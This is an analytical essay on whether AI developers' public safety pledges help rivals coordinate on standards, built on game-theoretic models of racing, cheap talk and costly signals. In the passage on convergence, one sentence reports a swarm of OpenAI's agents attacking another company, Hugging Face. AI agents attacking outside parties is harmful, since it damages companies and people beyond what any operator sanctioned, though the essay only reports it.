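# Do Public Safety Commitments Help AI Developers Coordinate on Safety Standards?

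## Safety pledges and the coordination problem they are meant to solve

A safety pledge, or public commitment, is an AI developer's public statement that it will do something, or refrain from doing something, for the sake of safety. Developers have pledged to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to protect model weights (the files that hold a trained model) from theft, to let in outside auditors, and sometimes to hold a model back. The pledges that get the most attention come from frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train the most capable models of the day or ones close to them. A safety standard is a practice or requirement that applies to several developers in the same way. Unlike a pledge, which a company can make alone, a standard needs at least two companies, and they are rivals. People inside and outside the industry disagree about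 whether pledges bring these rivals closer to common standards.

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). That September Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what safeguards it applies as models grow more capable. Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised to give such evaluators the same access as employees (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower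 AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*). On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and audits (terms listed in Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### Why a careful company can lose ground

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a new model nearly ready. Each can release it now, or spend three months testing it for dangerous behaviour first. Testing requires spending on salaries and computing time, but the delay is probably the bigger drawback. If B releases while A is still testing, B signs up customers who then find it a nuisance to switch, and gets first pick of scarce data, hardware and researchers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists these among the advantages of moving first.

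Companies do face this choice. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months because it was unsure the model was safe and did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". This is the company's own account, and nobody knows how well an earlier Claude would have sold. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

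In older industries, buyers often punish companies that take risks with safety, with help from courts and regulators. Askell and colleagues think this is the most likely reason drug companies do not race each other to the bottom on safety. B would face weaker pressure because buyers cannot easily judge how safe an AI model is, and often its maker cannot either. Much of the harm from a serious failure would also fall on people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues wrote this in 2019, when hardly any law dealt with AI. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic (2026) notes in announcing its revised policy, so the gap between AI and older industries has narrowed somewhat.

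Now suppose A expects B to release early and cuts its own tests to one month. B sees its lead shrink and cuts its tests too. This is a race to the bottom. The companies finish in roughly the order they would have finished in anyway, with riskier models. Some invented numbers, where a higher number is better for the company, show the structure:

| | B tests for three months | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
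| **A tests for three months** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A releases now** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by releasing now (4 rather than 3 if B waits, 1 rather than 0 if B releases), and the same is true for B. So both release and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

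If the reward for releasing while the rival tests falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because customers are wary of an untested model, A prefers to test if B tests and to release if B releases. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is sufficiently confident that the other will. If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, testing is worth 3*p* to A on average and releasing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so A prefers to test when *p* is above one half. In the original table, releasing is worth 3*p* + 1, which is always more than 3*p*, so A prefers to release however much it trusts B.

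Askell and colleagues generalise this into five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, which is *p*. The others are features of the payoffs: a large gain from mutual cooperation, a small loss for whoever cooperates alone, a small gain from exploiting a cooperative rival, and a large loss when nobody cooperates. A common standard can improve several of these at once. If A and B both know that the other must test for three months, neither falls behind by testing. Askell and colleagues stress that cooperating on safety does not mean ceasing to compete, and A and B can still compete over everything else. Antitrust enforcers may nevertheless consider an agreed delay anticompetitive. The Business Times described their attitude to coordinated pacing as unclear.

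This assumes that going first is very valuable, and Askell and colleagues admit that it may not be. The second company can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in some markets latecomers do better. Where that is true, A loses little by testing, and there is less of a coordination problem for pledges to solve.

### How pledges differ

Suppose A announces that it will test before release. The kind of pledge A has made strongly affects what B can conclude.

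A might make a unilateral commitment, saying that it will test for three months whatever B does. This gives B a clear example to follow but leaves A exposed to the zero in the table. A might instead make a conditional commitment, which applies only if stated conditions hold, by saying that it will test if B does. This protects A, but if both companies make such a commitment, each may wait for the other. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Askell and colleagues quote, makes an unusual conditional pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it if that rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Anthropic also calls the rules in its 2023 policy conditional, or "if-then", commitments, but the condition in those rules was the ability of Anthropic's own model. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic had to adopt stricter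 safeguards regardless of what rivals did.

The wording of a commitment also affects whether anyone can check it. Wang and colleagues ask that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show the company has met it. "We will run these tests for three months and publish the results" meets this standard. The 2023 White House text, in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", does not, because almost any conduct is compatible with it. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a writer whose team negotiated binding security agreements with companies for the US government makes the same complaint about the 2026 accord. No one can show that a company has broken the accord's promise, because the signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt controls.

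A precise pledge may still be impossible to check. Developer A could promise that only twelve named engineers will ever have access to its model weights, and developer B would have no way to find out whether this was true. Verification, in which someone other than the pledging company checks that it is keeping its pledge, requires a person with access. Often this is an external auditor, an outside body with enough access to judge whether a developer's safety controls exist and work. Amodei's September plan depends on such access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls placing evaluators permanently inside each company the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

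Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that require no sacrifice to send and bind nobody. A vague pledge that outsiders cannot check is close to cheap talk. A costly signal is an act that a sincere sender would accept and an insincere one would avoid, so it gives observers evidence of sincerity. Holding back a finished model for six months looks more like a costly signal, at least if rivals believe the developer did it for safety.

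### Three answers

Amodei is the best-known defender of the view that pledges start a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that when one company shows a responsible practice is workable, market-like pressure pushes the others to copy it. His main evidence comes from hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few such conversations those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. In the example, A's promise to test attracts engineers whom B also wants, so refusing to test now puts B at a disadvantage in hiring. Anthropic hoped in 2023 that policies like its own would grow into voluntary industry standards or shape later laws. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment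 on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is similarly favourable to the White House accord, seeing it as a path towards self-regulation that leaves some questions open.

Amodei concedes that a careful company influences others most when it is in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) considers this a bad trade-off in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that if even the best current practice is inadequate, a company that competes on both safety and capabilities draws its rivals further into the capabilities race, which is the dangerous one. Amodei does not claim that pledges are enough either, and most of his November essay proposes legislation.

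Sceptics raise several partly independent objections. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets developers decide the scope of their own oversight. Another objection is that pledges restrain only careful companies. If companies A and B sign the same pledge but only A means it, A tests while B releases, and the pledge leaves A worse off. Mowshowitz has a related worry, that he does not know how anyone could specify a published risk report that a determined developer would find hard to game.

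Some critics suspect that companies make pledges to stave off regulation. Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, welcomes the call to slow down but suspects an attempt to get ahead of government rules at a time of growing political pressure. The psychologist Gary Marcus, quoted in Nautilus, paraphrased the accord as "We agree not to be regulated." Motives are hard to establish from outside. Amodei's request for binding law two months later counts somewhat against the charge in his case, but it is little evidence of what the other signatories wanted.

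Others hold that pledges matter only when they are conditional, verified and backed by sanctions. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) makes a theoretical case for this, using a mathematical model of a short race between developers. In the model, punishing all risk-taking could lead to bad outcomes for society. Outcomes were better when developers could choose whether to enter a binding agreement to act safely, and either their peers or an institution punished only those who broke it. This held in every scenario the researchers considered, but they assumed that someone could detect and punish a breach. Whether anyone can do so is much of what is in dispute for AI developers. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly argues, from a policy perspective, that self-regulation needs binding enforcement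 or federal oversight behind it. Ben Buchanan, who helped to write the 2023 White House pledge, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that its drafters already recognised that voluntary pledges alone would not be enough.

Much of this disagreement is about the size of the numbers in the table. Amodei thinks a company that refuses to match a rival's safety practice badly damages its reputation. The sceptics think revenue far outweighs reputation, and those who want sanctions would rather add a penalty than wait to find out which view is right.

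### Four tests and a missing comparison

If pledges do help rivals to coordinate, some signs of it should be visible from outside:

1. Did rivals adopt similar pledges?
2. Did the contents converge, so that "testing" means much the same thing at A and at B?
3. Did the companies keep the pledges?
4. Did the pledges survive competition, and still hold once a rival had pulled ahead?

A pledge can easily pass one test and fail another, since every company might sign the same vague text and then carry on as before. Even a clear pass proves little about a pledge's effect, because nobody can directly observe what the same companies would have done if no one had pledged anything.

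When several labs adopt similar safety commitments, it is hard to tell whether they are following one another or responding to the same pressures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, and Anthropic counts this as a success for its example. But all three companies had made safety commitments to the White House two months before that policy appeared, and the same political pressure might have produced the frameworks anyway. In September 2026, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* reports (Berkowitz, 2026). This looks like imitation, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a shared body to test models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The whole industry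 had also just watched a swarm of OpenAI's agents attack another company, Hugging Face.

Convergence has the same weakness. A and B may end up with similar tests because a law requires them or because only a few good tests exist.

A company that keeps its pledge may have promised only what it was going to do anyway. If company A had always planned three months of testing, it can keep its pledge without changing its behavior. Wang and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend that companies report whether they acted differently than they would have without the commitment. Their own scores record whether a company has published evidence of a practice, but not why the practice exists. They also found that earlier signatories tended to score higher, perhaps because the pledge had more time to influence those companies, or perhaps because the most eager companies signed first.

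Whether a pledge survives can be a misleading sign of whether it worked. A pledge that places no burden on a company will survive any amount of competition. A pledge that a company later drops or weakens, as Anthropic did with parts of its policy in 2026, may still have kept safeguards in place for some years that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

Researchers have partial substitutes for the missing comparison. They can compare signatories with companies that did not sign, though careful companies are probably more likely to sign. They can compare a company's conduct before and after its pledge, but its models, its rivals and the law will have changed over the same months. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher decides who gets to make a promise, which gives a clean comparison, but the participants are people playing a game rather than frontier developers.

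## When an announcement can change what rivals do

Game theory can show when a rival would have a reason to respond to a pledge, but it cannot supply the missing comparison because its companies are hypothetical. Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to adopt a common testing standard before their next release. Neither sees the other's choice until both have decided. The numbers are again made up.

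| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A does not adopt** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Here *p* is again the chance that A gives to B adopting. Adopting is worth 4*p* to A, and not adopting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals *p* + 2. Adopting is at least as good when 3*p* is at least 2, so A adopts only if it thinks the chance of B adopting is at least 2/3. The same goes for B.

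This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither company gains by switching alone: both adopt, or neither does. If each company thinks the other is as likely as not to adopt, neither will, and each will get 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both adopted. Now suppose B announces that it will adopt. The payoffs stay the same, but A's estimate of the chance that B will adopt rises from one half to four fifths. Adopting is then worth 3.2 to A and holding back 2.8, so A adopts.

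Raise the reward for free-riding from 3 to 5 and this stops working:

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A does not adopt** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Not adopting is now worth 3*p* + 2 to A, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*, so the companies are again in a prisoner's dilemma. If they play it only once, no announcement helps.

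It is hard to tell from executives' statements which of these games they are in. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* describes the two men as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. But companies in both games prefer everyone pausing to nobody pausing (4 rather than 2), so the answers fit either one. It would be more revealing to ask whether Google DeepMind would pause if its rivals were going to pause whatever it did. An honest answer would be yes in the assurance game and no in the prisoner's dilemma.

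### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that announcements can be uninformative even in an assurance game. Suppose B does not intend to adopt. B gets 3 if A adopts and 2 if A does not, so B still wants A to believe that B will adopt. Because B has a reason to announce adoption whether or not it means to adopt, A learns nothing from the announcement. In Aumann's own example, the players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if neither does, while a free-rider gets 8 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Each player therefore needs to be at least 7/8 sure that the other will cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

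Charness (2000) reports in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* that John Harsanyi cited this argument when he decided to predict outcomes by risk alone, ignoring which equilibrium gives the players higher payoffs. For A and B, Harsanyi's rule predicts that neither will adopt, because each would choose not to if it thought the other equally likely to adopt or not.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reply by distinguishing two properties of a message. A message is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has an incentive to do what it said. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the prisoner's dilemma, "we will adopt" has neither property. In the assurance game it is self-committing, because a B that expects A to adopt gets 4 by adopting and 3 by not, but it is not self-signalling, for the reason Aumann gave. Farrell and Rabin accept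 that the objection has force but suspect that talk will still do a good deal to help the players coordinate.

That claim rests more on a judgement about people than on a proof. Farrell and Rabin accept that ignoring all cheap talk is always consistent with rationality, even when nobody has any reason to lie. But they think listeners who share a language with the speaker start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

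An announcement can change what A does even if many of its rivals would promise falsely. Suppose A initially thinks B is equally likely to adopt or not, and that a company which means to adopt always says so. If every company that does not mean to adopt also says so, the announcement leaves A's estimate at one half. If only half of them do, the estimate rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3, which is just enough. Aumann's objection therefore applies fully only when nearly every company without the intention would make the promise anyway. Vague pledges that nobody can check come closest to that, while a signal that is harder to send without intending to adopt would raise A's estimate further.

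Timing may matter too. Farrell, quoted by Charness, found Aumann's criticism compelling if the speaker chooses an action first and then a message to suit it, but much less clear if the message comes first. Schlag and Vida (2015) later built a formal theory around a similar distinction, between talk about future plans and talk about past actions. In Charness's experiment with students, messages produced cooperation in the assurance game and almost none in the prisoner's dilemma. For AI developers, the point about timing would favour pledges made before a company settles its release plans, because a company that has already decided to launch in March can word its February pledge to fit.

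The objection also depends on B getting 3 when it refuses and A adopts. If refusing made B look reckless in that case, so that it got 1 instead, a B that did not intend to adopt would prefer A to hold back too. It would then have no reason to mislead A, so its announcement would be self-signalling. The confidence each company needs that the other will adopt would also fall, from 2/3 to 2/5. Amodei's argument about reputation amounts to a claim that the payoff from refusing while the other company adopts is low.

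Announcements can also conflict when both companies make them. A and B may both want a common standard while each prefers the one its own staff wrote. Farrell and Rabin discuss a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the opera or a prize fight. If one announces the opera and the other the fight, they still don't know where to meet, even though either message alone would have been credible. More conversation helps, and Farrell and Rabin cite Rabin's result that, with enough rounds of talk, neither side should expect to do worse than if it had accepted the other's favourite. But bargaining over whose standard to use can cancel much of the gain from having a common one.

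### When the companies meet again

Frontier developers face each other again with every release, so a company that free-rides on one release may suffer for it at the next. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each adopts the standard as long as the other has always adopted it. If either fails to adopt it, the other abandons it for good. Game theorists call this policy a grim trigger.

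Whether it works depends on how much the companies care about later rounds. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one point in the next round. It is lower for an impatient company, and lower if there may not be a next round. Write *R* for the payoff when both adopt (4), *T* for the payoff from free-riding (5) and *P* for the payoff when neither adopts (2). Adopting for ever is worth *R*/(1 − δ). Cheating brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Multiply both by (1 − δ) and rearrange, and adopting is at least as good when

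δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3.

A company that values the next round at least a third as much as the current one has no reason to cheat, even though cheating would win any single round.

This assumes that A discovers B's cheating after one round. If discovery takes *k* rounds, B collects 5 points *k* times before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 1/3. δ must then be at least about 0.69 for *k* = 3, 0.83 for *k* = 6, and 0.91 for *k* = 12. If δ is fixed at 0.8, perhaps because each round has a one-in-five chance of being the last, cooperation can survive a detection lag of four rounds but not five. An outside auditor with regular access would shorten the lag.

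Repetition also gives announcements something to do. With δ at 0.8 and cheating discovered after one round, these are the total values of adopting conditionally (the grim trigger) and of never adopting:

| | B adopts conditionally | B never adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts conditionally** | A gets 20, B gets 20 | A gets 8, B gets 13 |
| **A never adopts** | A gets 13, B gets 8 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

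The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, a possibility that Askell and colleagues mention in a footnote. A should adopt conditionally if it thinks the chance of B doing the same is only 2/9 (about 22%) or more. If cheating takes three rounds to discover, the required chance rises to about 65%. Slow detection therefore discourages cooperation well before it makes cooperation impossible, because A has to be much surer of B to take the risk.

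In the one-round assurance game, a believable promise to adopt whatever happens gives B a good reason to adopt too. But if A makes that promise in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, B does better by free-riding for ever, earning 5 points a round (25 in all) instead of 4 (20 in all). So A has to announce that it will adopt for as long as B does. Askell and colleagues make a related point about trust. In games that unfold over time, A's willingness to cooperate depends on how likely B is to cooperate if A does and how likely B is to stop if A stops.

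Aumann's objection also applies here. A company that never means to adopt gets 13 if its rival adopts conditionally and 10 otherwise, so it too would announce a conditional policy. Farrell and Rabin make this argument about a producer who tells another, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." They add that the proposal could become self-signalling if getting caught left the cheat sufficiently worse off than if nobody had ever cooperated. In the table, the cheat would have to get less than 1.25 points, instead of 2, in each round after discovery, so a sanction on broken pledges could make the pledges more informative. Farrell and Rabin also point out that antitrust law forbids competitors from talking this way about prices, and that experiments generally support the ban. The ban suggests that lawmakers expect such talk to work some of the time.

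All of this works only if the race lasts long enough for later rounds to matter. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a race to a large final prize in which companies tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Companies that skip safety move faster but risk losing everything. In a short race, the prize is worth far more than anything the companies could earn along the way. If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, unsafe development takes over whenever the risk is below about 0.78, even though everyone would be better off developing safely at any risk above 0.33. Adding conditionally safe companies, which start out safe and then copy their rival's last move, does not change those limits. In a long race, safe and conditionally safe companies can prevail at risks where they would lose a short one. Askell and colleagues similarly warn that very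 rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-round game. If a company expects the next model to settle the contest, its δ is close to zero, and a threat about later releases will not change what it does.

### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), uses a more elaborate model that gives a better idea of when rivals could slow down without being forced to. Two firms choose their development speed continuously rather than in rounds, from zero (a pause) to one (a race). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a steady speed *g* between zero and one.

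The risk of disaster depends only on the capability of the leading firm. There is no risk while the leader stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, never falls as the leader moves further above the threshold, and it may rise. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β.

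Suppose both firms are at the threshold. Each can pace, advancing with the threshold at speed *g* without risk, or race. If both pace, each loses some profit growth from its own capability but avoids some of the damage from its rival's, so its net loss in profit growth is (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that paces alone loses (1 − *g*)α, because its rival keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the possible cases depend on how these two losses compare with the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard, which may rise. The right-hand column uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, from one of their illustrations.

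| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

In the low-risk region, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and either can secure its racing payoff whatever the other does, so they face no dilemma. The public may prefer pacing, since a disaster in the model costs the firms only their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about wider losses would pace more readily.

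In the middle region, both firms would rather pace, but they may race anyway. At an effective hazard of 0.9 in the illustration, if the firms start level, pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of initial profit and racing about 0.345. Neither firm can reach the better outcome by slowing down alone if its rival is determined to race. Above the upper limit, racing for ever is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three-part pattern in a much simpler race game, where both kinds of behaviour are stable when the risk of disaster is between about 0.515 and 0.921.

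The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model choose speeds but never send each other messages, so the paper is not evidence that pledges work. It does help identify where they might. In the low-risk region a promise to pace would not be self-committing, and above the upper limit the firms have good reason to pace without one. In the middle region the firms could end up at either outcome, and an announcement could determine which. With a constant hazard this region has width (1 − *g*)β, so it is widest where each firm's progress most reduces the other's profits. This is perhaps the opposite of what one would expect, since people usually treat fierce competition as a reason to dismiss pledges.

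Aumann's objection applies in the middle region too, because a firm that plans to race would still like its rival to slow down. But firms that can watch each other have an alternative to talking. In another example from the paper, a firm with a small lead tries pacing until its rival catches up, sees that the rival is still racing, and resumes racing. It ends up with about 1.5% less value than if it had raced throughout. That figure depends heavily on the invented parameters and the small lead, and a developer with a large lead would lose more. Still, trying to slow down need not be ruinous if a company can reverse the decision quickly.

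A pledge would have to account for how the pacing strategy works. The leader gives up its lead by waiting while the follower races until the two are level. The leader waits only if the threshold is not too far behind. If capabilities are already well ahead of safety, waiting takes too long and is too risky in the meantime, so the leader keeps racing. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all enlarge the region in which pacing is stable. However, when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains a possible outcome even if safety progresses almost as fast as the race itself.

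### Hidden progress and doubtful rivals

In the model so far, each firm sees exactly how capable its rival is. Real developers use new AI systems internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh extend the model to keep a firm's progress hidden until deployment, a fixed time *L* later. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. The rival can start racing then, but it cannot close the gap.

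Pacing is impossible at any lag if risk is low, and possible at every lag if the effective hazard is at or above the upper limit. Between these cases, if the hazard never exceeds the upper limit, the firms can sustain pacing only when the lag is at most a critical value *L**. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a discount rate of 3 and the illustration's other numbers, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives an *L** of about 0.61, where one unit of time is what a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. The figure has no real-world meaning, but the lag has the same effect as the detection lag in the repeated game. Once it is long enough, a firm gains more from the head start than it loses when cooperation ends. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through evaluators who work inside the company.

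Faster detection is not always an improvement, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper from July, studies firms whose decision to stop is permanent. Each firm learns of the other's stop after a random delay, and each suspects that the other may be the kind of firm that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster. If it is weaker, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. If trust is high, two firms willing to stop are unlikely to race forever.

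Firms in this model can cooperate in two ways. One firm can stop first and hope that the other follows, which is more attractive when news travels fast. Or both can stop on an agreed date, but fast news then tempts each firm to continue until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. In one numerical example, there is about an 8% chance (odds of 0.09) that the rival is willing to stop. An agreed date works if the average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped is longer than about 2.3 units of time. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the delay is shorter than about 0.56. Between those values, neither approach works and the firms race to disaster. A joint announcement of a pause on a set date resembles the second arrangement, so modestly better monitoring could in principle undermine it. The result depends on firms being unable to restart, and it may not carry over to pauses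 that a company can end at will.

### What makes cooperation easier

The five factors that Askell and colleagues identify fit into one inequality. Let *a* be a company's payoff when both adopt, *b* when it adopts alone, *c* when it free-rides and *d* when neither adopts. Adopting is the better choice when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

The table below shows where each factor fits in the one-round assurance game. The examples for every factor except trust come from what Askell and colleagues say about customers, regulators and courts.

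| Factor | Place in the assurance game | What could improve it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p*, which must reach 2/3 | Evidence of the rival's intentions and conduct |
| Shared upside | *a* = 4 | Customers who pay more for safer products |
| Low exposure | *b* = 0 | Customers who pay more for safer products |
| Low advantage | *c* = 3 | Liability for harm, or fines for neglecting safety |
| Shared downside | *d* = 2 | Customers who pay less for unsafe products |

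Raising *a* or *b* by one point, or cutting *c* or *d* by one point, lowers the required confidence from 2/3 to 1/2. An announcement alone changes only *p*. Announcements and incentives are therefore complements, because better payoffs reduce how much an announcement has to raise *p*. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, an announcement can achieve nothing until *c* comes down.

Askell and colleagues stress that trust and incentives reinforce each other. If A sees that B now has more to gain from cooperating, A has grounds to trust B more, and that trust makes cooperation more attractive to A. But one apparent breach by B can make A less trusting and more guarded, and B then responds in kind. They suggest that some forgiveness, which a grim trigger lacks, has strategic value because it keeps a misunderstanding from ending cooperation.

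Industry conditions also affect these numbers. When the leading companies are close together, a company gains more by free-riding, because a few weeks can change who is ahead. When a less careful company underestimates the danger, careful ones have reason to doubt that it will reciprocate. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting such mistaken beliefs, collaborating on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight and rewarding companies that meet higher standards.

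### What the models assume away

Each table in this section covers two companies, but six signed the September accord. Suppose each of the six faces the assurance payoffs, and the standard brings its benefits only if all six adopt it. To adopt, a company then needs to be 2/3 confident that the other five will all do so. If it treats their decisions as independent, it needs to be about 92% confident in each. Doubt about one company could be enough to keep the rest from adopting, and announcements from the others would not help.

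In most of these models, the companies are also identical and either cooperate or do not. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real cooperation comes in degrees, that a company may neglect safety without ever deciding to, and that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. A grim trigger is dangerous when breaches are ambiguous, because one misread test report could end cooperation permanently. The threat may also not be credible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race after a breach because racing is then most profitable. A company that slowed down because it feared a catastrophe might not want to start racing just to punish a rival, and the rival might guess this.

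Most of this work assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues do not find this plausible, but they use the assumption to analyse something like a worst case. They also warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Farrell and Rabin mention evidence that, when the stakes are moderate, people play the prisoner's dilemma as though it were an assurance game, apparently because they like to return cooperation. It is unclear whether a company with investors and a board would do the same.

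Fudenberg and Koh take the pace of safety research as given, though frontier developers do much of that research themselves and a pause might free up staff to do more. Perhaps most importantly, they also assume that firms agree about the danger. Suppose that, with the limits at 0.5 and 1, company A puts the effective hazard at 0.9 and company B puts it at 0.4. A believes that both would be better off pacing and sincerely announces that it will slow down if B does. B believes A but keeps racing, because by its own estimate the race is worth the risk.

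## What makes a pledge believable

An announcement can change a rival's plans only if the rival believes it, and Aumann's objection was that companies that don't intend to keep a promise would often make it anyway. Economists study this problem as signalling. Suppose there are two kinds of AI developer that outsiders cannot tell apart. A sincere developer wants to test its models properly, while an insincere one wants only the benefits of looking careful, such as easier hiring, a friendlier government and rivals who relax.

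Suppose a sincere company and an insincere one would each gain 5 from being believed. The burden of keeping a pledge to test for three months is 1 for the sincere company, because it had planned most of the testing anyway. The burden is 6 for the insincere company, because it would have to build a testing team from nothing and give up an early launch. The sincere company gains 5 − 1 = 4 by pledging. The insincere company would lose 1, so it stays silent. In this outcome, which economists call a separating equilibrium, only sincere companies pledge, so anyone who hears the pledge can believe it.

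If the insincere company loses only 3 by pledging instead of 6, copying the pledge brings it 5 − 3 = 2, so it pledges too. This could happen because outsiders accept a token version of the tests, or because the company can break the pledge and lose only 3 in reputation. The sincere company's pledge then no longer sets it apart, even though the sincere company has not changed.

A pledge can still be somewhat informative when some insincere companies make it. Suppose half of all developers are sincere, and a company that pledges gains 5 times the probability that observers assign to its being sincere. An insincere company gives up 3 to pledge. If every company pledged, that probability would stay at 50% and each would gain only 2.5, so some insincere companies would drop out. In equilibrium, two thirds of the insincere companies pledge. A pledge then raises the probability of sincerity from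 50% to 60%, which makes the gain exactly 3. But 60% is below the 2/3 that company A needed before it would adopt a standard in the one-round assurance game. If insincere companies gave up less than 2.5 to pledge, all of them would pledge and observers would learn nothing.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) states that, in general, a signal separates the two kinds of sender if the burden of sending it is, for the worse one, at least as great as the benefit of passing for the better one. The least burdensome signal that works just meets this condition (a burden of 5 in the example), and any burden beyond that is wasted. In the paper's model, people use AI to produce the work that others judge them by, which can make imitation so easy that the signal stops working. Safety documents may have the same problem, since a company that does little testing can now have a model draft a thorough-looking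 framework.

Several deterrents can combine to discourage false pledges. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), which deals with AI agents that advertise their reliability to one another, adds the burden of passing checks to the future losses from getting caught. Honest claims stand out once the total exceeds the gain from overclaiming. A developer therefore does not need a single sacrifice large enough to deter impostors by itself, since an audit that is hard to fake and a reputation that is painful to lose might together be enough.

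### Four kinds of costly signal

CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, sorted costly signals in AI into four kinds in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The kinds differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

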